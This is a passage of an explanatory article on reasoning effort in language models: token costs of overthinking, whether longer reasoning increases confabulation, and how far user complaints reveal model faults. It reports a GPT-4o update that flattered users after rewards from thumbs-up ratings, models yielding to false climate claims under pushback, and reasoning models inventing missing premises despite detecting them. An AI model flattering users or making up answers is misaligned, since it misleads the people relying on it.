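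The largest gap is between DeepSeek and GPT-5.4, with DeepSeek using 26 times as many tokens, but several things inflate it. The team picked the problems for their spread in token use, and compared DeepSeek at its highest effort setting with OpenAI's model at its middle one. The GPT-5.4 counts also look wrong, because its average on the mathematics problems falls as effort rises, from 4,646 tokens at low to 3,235 at medium and 659 at high. GPT-5.5 is a safer comparison. Even at xhigh effort, where it got 90% right, it used less than a sixth of DeepSeek's tokens.

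Within the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model tested (9B) used 4.4 times as many tokens as the largest (397B) and solved less than a third as many problems. On mathematics it averaged over 200,000 tokens and got 9% right, which suggests that many runs repeated the same reasoning until they hit a limit. It still cost slightly less per correct answer, at 8 cents ($3.50 for 43 correct answers) compared with 9 cents for the 397B model ($12.30 for 135). Du and colleagues call the cost of excessive reasoning an "overthinking tax" and argue that it can make a small model more expensive than a large one. Qwen3.6-27B is a better example of this than the 9B model, since it cost $35.40 and got only 52% right.

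### The models of mid and late 2026

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing tokens per task, which is the total output from running its Intelligence Index divided by the number of tasks. On the September version of the index, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at max effort, but Astra used 27,000 tokens per task and Fable used 78,000.

A year earlier, Claude models were more concise than their rivals. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 needed 48 million tokens for the whole Index, compared with 81 million for GPT-5.1 and 92 million for Gemini 3 Pro, both at high effort. By July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash while using fewer tokens than any of them. *Gemini Takes the Lead* notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored much higher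 than its predecessor, but used roughly the same number of tokens.

Comparing the models only at max effort would be unfair to Fable. The next table uses the version of the Index from before September 9. Sol's costs are estimates from a blog post, *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs*. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model and effort | Index score | Tokens for the whole Index | Cost per task |
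|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 51 | – | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 56 | 12 million | $0.29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 57 | – | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 59 | – | $0.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 61 | – | $0.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low | 58 | 13.1 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1, xhigh | 65 | – | $2.72 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | 66 | 143.7 million | $3.76 |

Fable at low effort scored higher than Sol at medium effort while using almost the same number of tokens. Raising Fable's effort from low to max added 8 points and 130 million tokens. The last of those points came from moving from xhigh to max, which added $1.04 to the cost of each task. Claude Opus 5's token use has a similar range. On a test of office work, it used about eight times as many tokens at max as at low, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

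Small open-weight models can use as many tokens as the leading models and score much lower. Google's Gemma 4 26B used 114 million tokens on the Index and scored 4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 26B A4B*. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 110 million tokens and a score of 50 for that model. For newer models such as Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, readers can compare the token charts with the scores on the company's leaderboards.

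### Do models match their effort to the question?

Developers have two ways to avoid both overthinking and underthinking. With adaptive reasoning, the model itself decides to reason briefly on easy questions and at length on hard ones. With routing, separate software makes that decision before the model starts.

Most reasoning models adapt to a question's difficulty to some extent. In OptimalThinkingBench, GPT-OSS-120B used about 32 times as many tokens on hard items as on easy ones, o3 used 27 times as many, and Sonnet 4 about 20 times. Qwen3-235B used 7 times as many and Magistral Small 5 times. These ratios are approximate because the hard counts include the answer. The models with the highest combined scores also adapt the most.

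Models sometimes adjust the length of their reasoning to things other than difficulty. Aggarwal and colleagues found that models reasoned much longer when the answer was a number, even if the question only asked for a simple fact. Adding irrelevant options to a multiple-choice question lengthened the Qwen3 models' reasoning by about 42 tokens per option. The common prompt "Let's think step by step" made Qwen3 models use 10% more tokens on easy questions and slightly lowered their accuracy. Telling them not to overthink reduced token use on easy questions by 23% without lowering accuracy, but lowered accuracy on hard questions by about one point.

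Du and colleagues found that OpenAI's models generally used more tokens on problems that fewer models solved, while Gemini 3 Pro used about 20,000 tokens on almost every problem. But on the hardest problems, the OpenAI models often reasoned at great length and still failed, whereas a model that adapted perfectly would also stop early on problems it could not solve.

Routing has helped, though less than it could. Aggarwal and colleagues tested a published router that labels each question simple or complex and turns Qwen3's reasoning off or on accordingly. Averaged over several Qwen3 models, the combined score rose from 24.3 with reasoning always on to 46.9 with the router. A router that never confused the easy and hard sets would have reached 61.2. The published router cut the tokens used on easy questions from 1,544 to 876, so it presumably left reasoning on for more than half of them. It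 also turned reasoning off for some hard questions, and accuracy on the hard set fell from 45.9% to 41.7%.

Training models to reason less can also make them less accurate on hard questions. Aggarwal and colleagues tested six combinations of model and training method, and five lost accuracy on the hard set, by up to 13 points. The exception used a method called AdaptThink, which cut the model's tokens on easy questions by 82% and slightly raised its accuracy on hard ones. On questions outside mathematics, it cut tokens by only 37%.

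These experiments used open-weight models from 2025, so they don't show how well the adaptive modes in current products work. People who set the effort themselves can also waste money by choosing the wrong model. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every effort level of Terra, the middle model in the line, some level of Sol or Luna performed at least as well and cost no more.

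### Is long reasoning on easy questions a fair price?

This extra reasoning could still be reasonable, because nobody knows for certain in advance which questions are hard, and a wrong answer is usually worse than a few hundred unnecessary tokens. At $50 per million output tokens, the price of both Astra and Fable 5.1 in September, the 706 tokens that Sonnet 4 averaged on an easy question would cost under 4 cents.

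Judged by errors avoided, Sonnet 4's reasoning on easy questions was about as good a use of tokens as its reasoning on hard ones. With reasoning on, its error rate on the easy set fell from 2.6% to 0.7%, which took about 37,000 tokens for each extra correct answer. On the hard set, reasoning raised accuracy from 32.1% to 58.3%, and each extra correct answer took about 45,000 tokens.

By the same calculation, Qwen3-235B used about 117,000 tokens per extra correct answer on easy questions and 29,000 on hard ones. Nearly all its gain on the easy set seems to have come from the mathematics problems, as reasoning raised its accuracy on the general questions by only 0.2 points. So the defense works for a model that reasons briefly and becomes more accurate, but not for one that generates 1,600 tokens regardless. Users also have to wait longer. At the 62 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis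 lists for Fable 5.1, 1,600 tokens take about 26 seconds, which is a long time for an easy question.

A model can be reliable on hard questions without reasoning at length on easy ones. GPT-OSS-120B used a tenth as many tokens as Qwen3-235B on the easy set and was slightly more accurate on the hard set.

A model can still do too little work, and GPT-6 Astra may be an example. On coding tasks, it used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 7 points higher. But on Artificial Analysis' test of office work, it took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, and its rating fell by about 45 points. The test doesn't show why the rating fell, but stopping too soon is one possible cause.

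## Does more reasoning make a model confabulate less or more?

More reasoning can do either. On questions about obscure facts, turning reasoning on usually increases a model's correct answers, and in many models it also reduces false ones. Raising the reasoning effort further often increases false answers again. In 2025, models trained to reason were worse than models without that training at declining to answer questions that have no answer.

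Isolating the effect of reasoning requires comparing the same model with more and less reasoning. A comparison between Claude and Gemini would also reflect differences in their size, training data and how often they decline to answer.

### One model at several effort levels

AA-Omniscience suits this comparison because it invites models to decline, and Artificial Analysis often runs the same model at several reasoning levels. The table uses the March 2026 leaderboard kept by Jackson and colleagues, which still had the original 6,000 questions. Wrong answers and net scores are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate, before rounding.

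| Model and effort (v1, March 2026) | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 28 | 62 | 86% | −34 |
| GPT-5, low | 37 | 47 | 76% | −10 |
| GPT-5, medium | 39 | 49 | 80% | −10 |
| GPT-5, high | 41 | 49 | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 18 | 72 | 88% | −54 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 22 | 33 | 42% | −11 |
| GPT-5 mini, high | 24 | 41 | 54% | −17 |
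| GPT-5.2, medium | 38 | 38 | 61% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, xhigh | 44 | 45 | 80% | −1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low | 47 | 45 | 85% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high | 56 | 40 | 91% | 16 |

GPT-5 got most of the benefit from a small amount of reasoning. Raising reasoning effort from minimal to low added 9 right answers per 100 and removed 15 wrong ones, while raising it from low to high added only 3 right answers and about 1 wrong one.

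Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate rose from 85% to 91% at high effort, but only because it answered more questions correctly and declined even fewer of the rest. Its wrong answers fell from 45 to 40 per 100 questions, so high effort scores better whatever the penalty for errors.

Between medium and high reasoning, GPT-5 mini attempted about 10 more questions per 100, but its right answers rose by fewer than 2. Only about 18% of the extra attempts were therefore gains, far below the 50% needed to break even under the net score, which fell by six points. Between medium and xhigh, GPT-5.2 attempted 13 more questions per 100 and gained 6 right answers, or 46%, so its net score fell by one point. A one-point change could easily be chance, but GPT-5 mini's six-point drop is too large for that. GPT-5.2 at xhigh would still be the better choice for a user who would deduct less than about 0.86 points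 for a wrong answer, instead of the full point the net score uses.

Eleven models on the March board have results for two or more levels of reasoning, not counting "minimal" or runs with reasoning off. Ten gave more wrong answers at the highest level than at the lowest, and eight had a lower net score. Only Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers. Six of the eleven models are OpenAI's, three are Amazon's, and none is a Claude model, so this pattern may not apply to other companies' models.

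### Turning reasoning off and on

The same board has results for seven Claude models both with and without reasoning. Six gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned, and the seventh, Haiku 4.5, gave about as many. The effect of reasoning was less consistent across other companies' models.

| Model (v1, March 2026) | Right per 100, off → on | Wrong per 100, off → on | Net score, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
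| GPT-5.1 (on = high) | 29 → 38 | 64 → 32 | −35 → 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41 → 46 | 45 → 32 | −4 → 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 → 22 | 32 → 22 | −9 → 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24 → 33 | 71 → 54 | −47 → −21 |
| GLM-5 | 23 → 27 | 34 → 25 | −11 → 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23 → 34 | 37 → 42 | −14 → −8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 21 → 27 | 52 → 69 | −32 → −42 |

With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 gave half as many wrong answers. Kimi K2.5 gave more wrong answers, but its right answers increased by more, so reasoning still improved its net score. GLM-4.6 gave 7 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones.

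These comparisons usually also vary the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Artificial Analysis normally runs reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 and others at 0. That difference probably can't explain a halving of wrong answers, but it is a reason not to read much into a change of a point or two.

### The newest models

More effort has brought Claude Fable 5.2 a small, steady gain in right answers. On the December leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, each step in effort from high to max added about one right answer per 100 questions, or about 30 of the 3,000, while wrong answers stayed at 12 or 13 per 100.

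GPT-6 Astra's net score did not improve above high effort. On the September version of the board, Artificial Analysis gave it 44 at high, 43 at xhigh and no more than 43 at max. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a wait before the answer begins of 6 seconds at medium, the default, about 37 seconds at high and 200 seconds at max. Max effort does help on the Intelligence Index, where Astra scores 57, compared with 55 at high.

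Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the December board, was measured at medium effort. The third-lowest rate on the board is 8%, so if Artificial Analysis also lists Carbon at high effort, its rate there is at least 8%. Such an increase could still be worthwhile. If Carbon failed to answer half the questions correctly, doubling its rate from 4% to 8% would add only about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions, and a gain of more than 2 right answers would outweigh them. About half of Astra's failures at max effort are already false answers, so it needs a larger gain in knowledge than Carbon does to make up for any increase in its rate.

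The scores a company publishes at launch may hide these effects entirely. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer from OpenAI's launch post: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." A list of maximums can combine results that no single setting achieves. GPT-5, for example, had its best accuracy at high effort but its lowest hallucination rate at low effort. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, also told Fortune that Astra's system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

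### Questions with no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, so declining to answer one reflects a gap in the model's knowledge. Declining is also right when the question is flawed, but reasoning seems to have helped less in those cases.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 sets of questions. These included questions that had no known answer, rested on a false assumption, left out necessary details, asked for a subjective judgment or relied on outdated information. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, and the decline also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects in which developers train these models most directly. Larger models were little better at abstaining than small ones.

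This result concerns training, which changes the model's weights, so it doesn't predict what happens when a user raises the effort setting. It is also an average over models available by mid-2025, and the effect of reasoning varies widely among the models on the March board. GLM-4.6 was much more likely to guess when it reasoned, while GLM-5, from the same company, was less likely to.

Mathematics problems with a missing premise are a useful special case. Suppose Ana buys some pens at $2 each and pays with a $20 note, and the question is how much change she gets. The number of pens is missing. A good response points this out, or gives the change as 20 − 2n dollars for n pens. A model that settles on five pens and answers "$10" has made up a premise, though the rest of its calculation may be correct.

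*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but fail to abstain when a problem is unsolvable. (Wu and colleagues found something similar with web search.) This partly supports the expectation that a model that works through a problem should notice when it can't be solved. If the model already has that information, more reasoning time may not help it abstain. The study proposes a method for getting such models to abstain more often.

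Newer models can do well on related tasks, as GPT-5.5 did on HALC-Bench, but that test didn't vary reasoning effort, so we can't tell whether reasoning contributed. Xie and colleagues varied o4-mini's reasoning effort on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions and found no benefit from more reasoning.

### Why reasoning might push in both directions

Reasoning could reduce confabulation by improving recall. A model that writes down what it associates with a court case may come across a name it couldn't produce at once. With reasoning on, GPT-5.1 attempted 70 questions per 100 instead of 93, yet got 9 more right. Its gain therefore didn't come from guessing more, which can also raise accuracy. The board doesn't show how reasoning helped the model recall those facts, so the explanation that it worked through associations is conjecture.

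Reasoning could also help a model recognize when it can't answer a question correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest example. With reasoning, it gave between 9 and 10 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but its accuracy didn't change, so reasoning doesn't seem to have improved its recall. If it had become more cautious in general, it would normally have given fewer right answers too, so it was probably declining mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

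Longer reasoning may also increase confabulation, because it gives a model more chances to produce a candidate answer, find a few facts that fit, and end up treating the answer as established. GPT-5 mini's results at high effort fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the model recalled more half-remembered facts and its standard for answering stayed the same.

The experiments on harmful overthinking don't show whether more reasoning makes a model confabulate more or less. They force an answer at every point where the reasoning is cut off, so they can't detect a model that would have declined to answer after 200 tokens but confabulated after 2,000. A tester could adapt the method to an open-weight model by allowing "I don't know" as one of the forced answers. If the share of "I don't know" answers fell as the reasoning got longer while the share of wrong answers rose, that would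 be good evidence that further reasoning leads models to confabulate when they would otherwise have declined.

The remaining explanation, which Kalai and colleagues and Jackson and colleagues support, is that training rewards attempts. Training for reasoning could make this worse if it consists largely of problems that have answers, because declining those problems would never be rewarded. This explanation fits the AbstentionBench result and the finding that models internally distinguish unsolvable problems from solvable ones but answer them anyway. Neither result, however, separates the effect of the reward from that of the longer reasoning that comes with it. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, give one copy additional unsolvable problems with a reward for declining them, and compare the copies at equal reasoning length.

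Of these explanations, I'd expect training to account for most of the differences between models.

Reasoning alone doesn't determine how much a model confabulates. The best evidence is that its effect can reverse quickly within one company's line of models. Reasoning added 17 wrong answers per 100 in GLM-4.6 but removed 6 in GLM-4.7 and 9 in GLM-5, although all three models reason before they answer. Models from one company can also differ widely at the same effort setting, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did at max.

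### What to expect from each type of task

More reasoning usually reduces errors on problems that contain all the information needed to solve them, such as those in mathematics and programming, until few errors remain. GPT-5.5 follows this pattern on OckBench.

For facts recalled from memory, some reasoning is usually better than none, but the highest setting is often no more reliable than a middle one. The best level depends on the model and on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Running a sample of questions at two levels and counting right, wrong and declined answers separately can help in choosing between them.

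A high effort setting is a poor safeguard against confabulation on questions that may be unanswerable. A model may detect that a detail is missing and still make one up, so a user who suspects that a question is missing information should ask the model directly whether it contains enough to answer.

The evidence that more reasoning reduces confabulation is weakest for work with documents and sources. Vectara's results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, and extra effort didn't reliably help on HalluHard. For this kind of work, checking the answer against the source is more dependable than having the model reason for longer.

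## What can user reports tell you about a model's errors?

User reports can show that a model or product has a fault, and sometimes what kind, but you can rarely learn from them how often it occurs. In 2025 and 2026, complaints about Claude pointed to real defects that Anthropic's tests had missed. In other cases, the model's behavior had changed but its abilities had not, or users had misjudged how well a tool was working.

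### What a typical post leaves out

Suppose someone writes, "The new version makes things up and thinks forever." This may well be true, but a reader deciding whether to switch models would need to know several other things:

- How many prompts the writer tried. One invented reference in an afternoon and one in a year of daily use can lead to the same post.
- Which version and setting produced the answers. "Thinks forever" may describe a high effort setting rather than the model.
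- Whether web search was on. Searches take time too, and a false statement may come from a web page.
- Who checked the answer, and against what.
- What came earlier in the conversation. A study backed by UNESCO and University College London found that all 15 models tested eventually gave up accurate answers about the climate when users pushed back, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026). A screenshot of the last answer would show the false claim but not the pressure that led to it.
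- How many people had no trouble and therefore posted nothing.

A chatbot's answers can also vary with the user's subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations, according to *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* from NewsGuard, a company that audits chatbots for false claims.

Users can easily tell when a model takes too long, but they notice a confabulation only if they already know the answer or look it up. Most readers would not have noticed that the three titles given for Adam Kalai's dissertation were invented. Complaints therefore probably overrepresent crude errors, such as a wrong count of letters in a word, and underrepresent the convincing ones that do more harm.

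The number of complaints also depends on how many people use a product. If 10 million people each ask a chatbot five questions a day and it gets 1% of them wrong, it gives 500,000 wrong answers a day. If one in 10,000 of those leads to a public post, there will be 50 posts a day. A rival with the same error rate and a tenth of the users would get five. If a news story then made people twice as likely to post, the first chatbot would get 100 posts a day with no change in its error rate.

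### How little a few tries can show

Some users do count, and report that a model answered 20 questions without a mistake. If the true error rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^20. This drops to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A model that answers 20 questions correctly in a row could still have an error rate of about one in seven. The table gives this upper bound on the error rate for other numbers of tries.

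| Tries without an error | Highest error rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

For 20 tries or more, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer.

Errors are no more informative in small numbers. By the same standard, one error in 20 tries is compatible with any rate from about 0.3% to 22%. One error in one try rules out only rates below 5%. Comparing versions is even harder. Suppose the old version made one error in ten tries and the new one made three in ten. The new one looks three times as bad, but if the two versions were equally good, the new one would still make at least three of the four errors 29% of the time.

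All these figures assume that the tries are a fair sample of what the user asks. The tries in public posts usually aren't, because an error is often why someone posts. For example, someone might see a mistake, run the question four more times and report "one wrong in five". The first failure was certain to be counted, so only the four later tries are evidence of how often the model gets that question wrong.

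### Asking the same questions every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tried to measure what a single screenshot can't show. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its fact checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) puts the number of models at five. The first report covers 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People scored the answers by hand against five criteria:

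- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot conveys uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the model recognizes when its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same from day to day and when the wording of the question changes.
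- Civic responsibility: whether the answer is balanced on questions that matter to democracy and avoids spreading misinformation.

The models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive civic topics. But some presented outdated information as current, or missed a change in a policy or a figure. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ among its four nations. The models cited sources unevenly. In a handful of cases their answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

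A screenshot can hide each of these problems. Suppose a model gets a question wrong on one day in five, at random. Among users who ask it once, about four in five will see a correct answer and the rest will see an error, so their posts will conflict even though everyone is reporting honestly. Someone who asked the question daily for ten weeks would see about 14 wrong answers, and the pattern would be obvious.

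The dates of the errors can also help to explain them. Errors scattered over the ten weeks would suggest randomness in how the model generates text or in what its searches return. A lasting switch from right to wrong on one date would suggest that the company had updated something or that the facts had changed. A single answer can't distinguish between these explanations.

Errors about differences between the four UK nations are hard to see for a different reason. England requires photo ID at council elections and Scotland doesn't, so if a chatbot tells everyone to bring ID, its answer will look correct to a reader in England. An outdated benefit rate will look correct to anyone who remembers the old one. Neither reader would have a reason to complain.

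The study's weakness is that it uses only 22 questions. Asking them daily for ten weeks gives about 1,540 answers per model, but the 70 answers to each question are mainly evidence about that question. A model's overall error rate therefore has a margin of error of up to about 20 percentage points, so the study is much better at showing that answers vary than at ranking models. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* promises to publish the results in full, which would let others check the scoring.

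The benchmark grew out of an earlier trial. In August, Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major errors from five months of asking several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. The subjects included AI-generated images, wars and supposed quarrels in the royal family. Staff asked both before and after the charity published articles on the claims, and some models still gave misinformation after publication. Models later gave correct answers to some questions they had got wrong, but Grok corrected one error and added another.

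That trial tested especially difficult questions, because many web pages may repeat a fast-spreading false claim while none correct it. NewsGuard, whose audits test claims in the month they spread, similarly notes that models begin to cite corrections once those exist. The 39 errors are good evidence that chatbots can fail when someone uses them to check a rumor, but they can't be turned into an error rate for ordinary questions, any more than a count of complaints can.

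### When the complaints were right

User reports can reveal faults that tests weren't designed to find. Tests cover only the questions someone thought to include, usually under controlled settings. Users try a wider range of questions in the actual product, with its routing, hidden instructions and any changes the company has just made.

In September 2025, the blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* complained of "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The complaint was typical and had some basis. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that ran Claude in August and early September.

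The first, from August 5, initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic sharply increased the errors, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

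The second bug, introduced on August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the replies, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The third bug appeared when new code for choosing the next token exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, software that translates programs into chip instructions. The system sometimes ignored the most probable token, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

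Anthropic admits that its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The small share of affected requests may also have hidden the problem. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a test of 1,000 questions will include about eight of them. Even if all eight answers failed, the score would drop by less than one percentage point, which is well within the noise. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

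But the complaints were also difficult to use. Early reports were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback. Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints jumped on August 29, the company didn't immediately connect them to the traffic change. The most useful reports described a specific change, included an example of the odd behavior, or showed a pattern across several uses. For instance, user reports about Claude Opus 3 matched the third bug and led engineers to undo the change for that model too. They also undid it for Sonnet 4, though they had never reproduced the bug there, so complaints about Sonnet 4 remain only partly explained.

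Users can be right about a problem without being right about its cause. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and blamed the bugs alone. Outsiders can't verify that denial, but the bugs are enough to explain the kinds of failure the company describes.

### Six weeks of complaints about Claude Code

A second case, in spring 2026, had nothing to do with the model's weights. Anthropic traced complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products:

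| Date | Change | Effect | Undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default effort cut from high to medium | Less reasoning on each task | April 7 |
| March 26 | Bug in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive | By April 20 |
| April 16 | Instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words | Lower coding quality | April 20 |

Anthropic had cut the effort because some users waited so long at the high setting that the program appeared frozen. Its internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, but users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The test results and the complaints could both have been accurate, because a small average loss may be concentrated in the hardest tasks, which programmers are most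 likely to remember.

The two complaints in the invented post, "makes things up" and "thinks forever", can therefore need opposite fixes. A company that lowers the model's reasoning effort because users complain about slow answers may get more complaints about bad answers.

The March 26 change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026) explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the program instead kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session. According to LeadDev, the bug also used up customers' allowances faster than expected. Because the bug began only after a long break, someone who started a new session each morning might never have encountered it, even if a colleague who left one open over lunch would have had it all afternoon.

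According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the three changes reached different users at different times, so the symptoms people described varied widely. Developers who used the model through the API were unaffected, so a benchmark run through the API would have missed the problems that other users correctly reported.

*Mystery solved* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing more than 234,000 tool calls. An audit this large avoids the small-sample problem of a single post, and it doesn't depend on memory because it uses saved records. But it covers only the kind of work found in those sessions.

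### A decline that was mostly a change in behavior

In the spring and summer of 2023, many users said that GPT-4 had become worse. OpenAI denied making it less capable, and one of its executives suggested that people notice more faults as they use a model more heavily. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions. When asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime, the March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%.

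All 500 numbers were prime, which made a change in the model's default guess look like a collapse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also tried numbers that weren't prime, and found that the March version called nearly everything prime while the June version called nearly everything composite. Neither version was reliably testing the numbers, but using only primes made the March version look very accurate and the June version very inaccurate.

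The paper's coding result had a similar problem. The share of programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The marks made the code easier to display in a chat window but stopped it from running when a tester pasted in the whole reply.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the prime test with equal numbers of primes and composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, and they attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to work step by step when told to. So the change users noticed was real, and the new version was worse for anyone whose prompts or software relied on the old behavior, even if different instructions could have restored much of the performance. But the evidence didn't support the broader claim that GPT-4 had lost the underlying ability.

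### When people misjudge their own experience

People can be wrong even about work they have just finished. In 2025, the research organization METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

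The trial measured speed rather than confabulation, and it used tools from early 2025. The size of the misjudgment is still relevant, though. The participants were experts who did the work themselves, yet their average impression was wrong about the direction of the effect. A user who feels that a chatbot "hardly ever makes things up" has much weaker feedback to go on, since many errors are never discovered.

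In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, programmers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. Many programmers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some declined to take part. The missing tasks were probably ones where AI helped most, so METR thought the real speed-up was likely larger. The 2025 slowdown therefore can't be used to judge current tools. The follow-up also had a version of the silent-user problem, because random assignment can't correct for people choosing which tasks to submit.

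### What preference votes measure

Public voting sites collect impressions on a far larger scale. On the best known, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. In the usual form, if R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the predicted chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

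A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Hiding the models' names removes the effect of brand loyalty, and collecting many votes removes most random error.

A vote records which answer someone preferred, and most voters don't look up the facts. A voter who doesn't check has good reason to choose a plausible title for a Harvard dissertation over "I don't know". The models that decline most appropriately could therefore lose votes, for much the same reason that they lose points on accuracy. Collecting more votes would only give a more precise estimate of the same preference.

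Style measurably affects the ratings. In 2024, the site's researchers adjusted the ratings for length and formatting and found that length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked around thirtieth when the site tested it.

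Training a model on users' approval can make it less truthful. Also in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users in the trial before release had liked it, but some expert testers had given a better warning by saying that something felt slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

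Votes are still good evidence about things the user can judge best, such as whether an explanation is clear or an email has the right tone. They can also reflect accuracy when voters can test the answer, for instance by running code.

### What makes a report useful

A report is most useful when someone else can repeat what the user did. That requires the exact prompt, the whole conversation, the date, the product, the version, the effort setting and whether search was on. It also requires the correct answer, with a source, and a count that includes the successes. An invented report about the dissertation question could fit in a few lines:

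"I tested GPT-6 Sol in the ChatGPT web app on December 3, using medium thinking. I asked the same question in 20 new chats with search off, and the model gave the right title in 2, invented a title in 7 and refused to answer in 11. With search on, it was right 19 times and wrong once. I took the correct title from the title page. The counts don't include the error that prompted this test."

The new chats keep one wrong answer from influencing the next, and the second set shows that search largely fixes the problem. But the report covers only one question, so it can't show how often the model confabulates in general. Twenty different questions, chosen before seeing any answers, would give a better estimate.

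A useful complaint about overthinking includes the waiting time, the number of billed tokens if the user can see it, and whether a lower effort setting gives the same answer. The best evidence for a suspected decline comes from rerunning an old prompt several times under the same settings and comparing the results with the saved answer. If the API gives good answers and the app doesn't, the fault is probably in the product, as it was with Claude Code in 2026. Sending the conversation through the product's feedback button also helps, because the company's engineers may otherwise be unable to see it.

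## How do you compare two models fairly?

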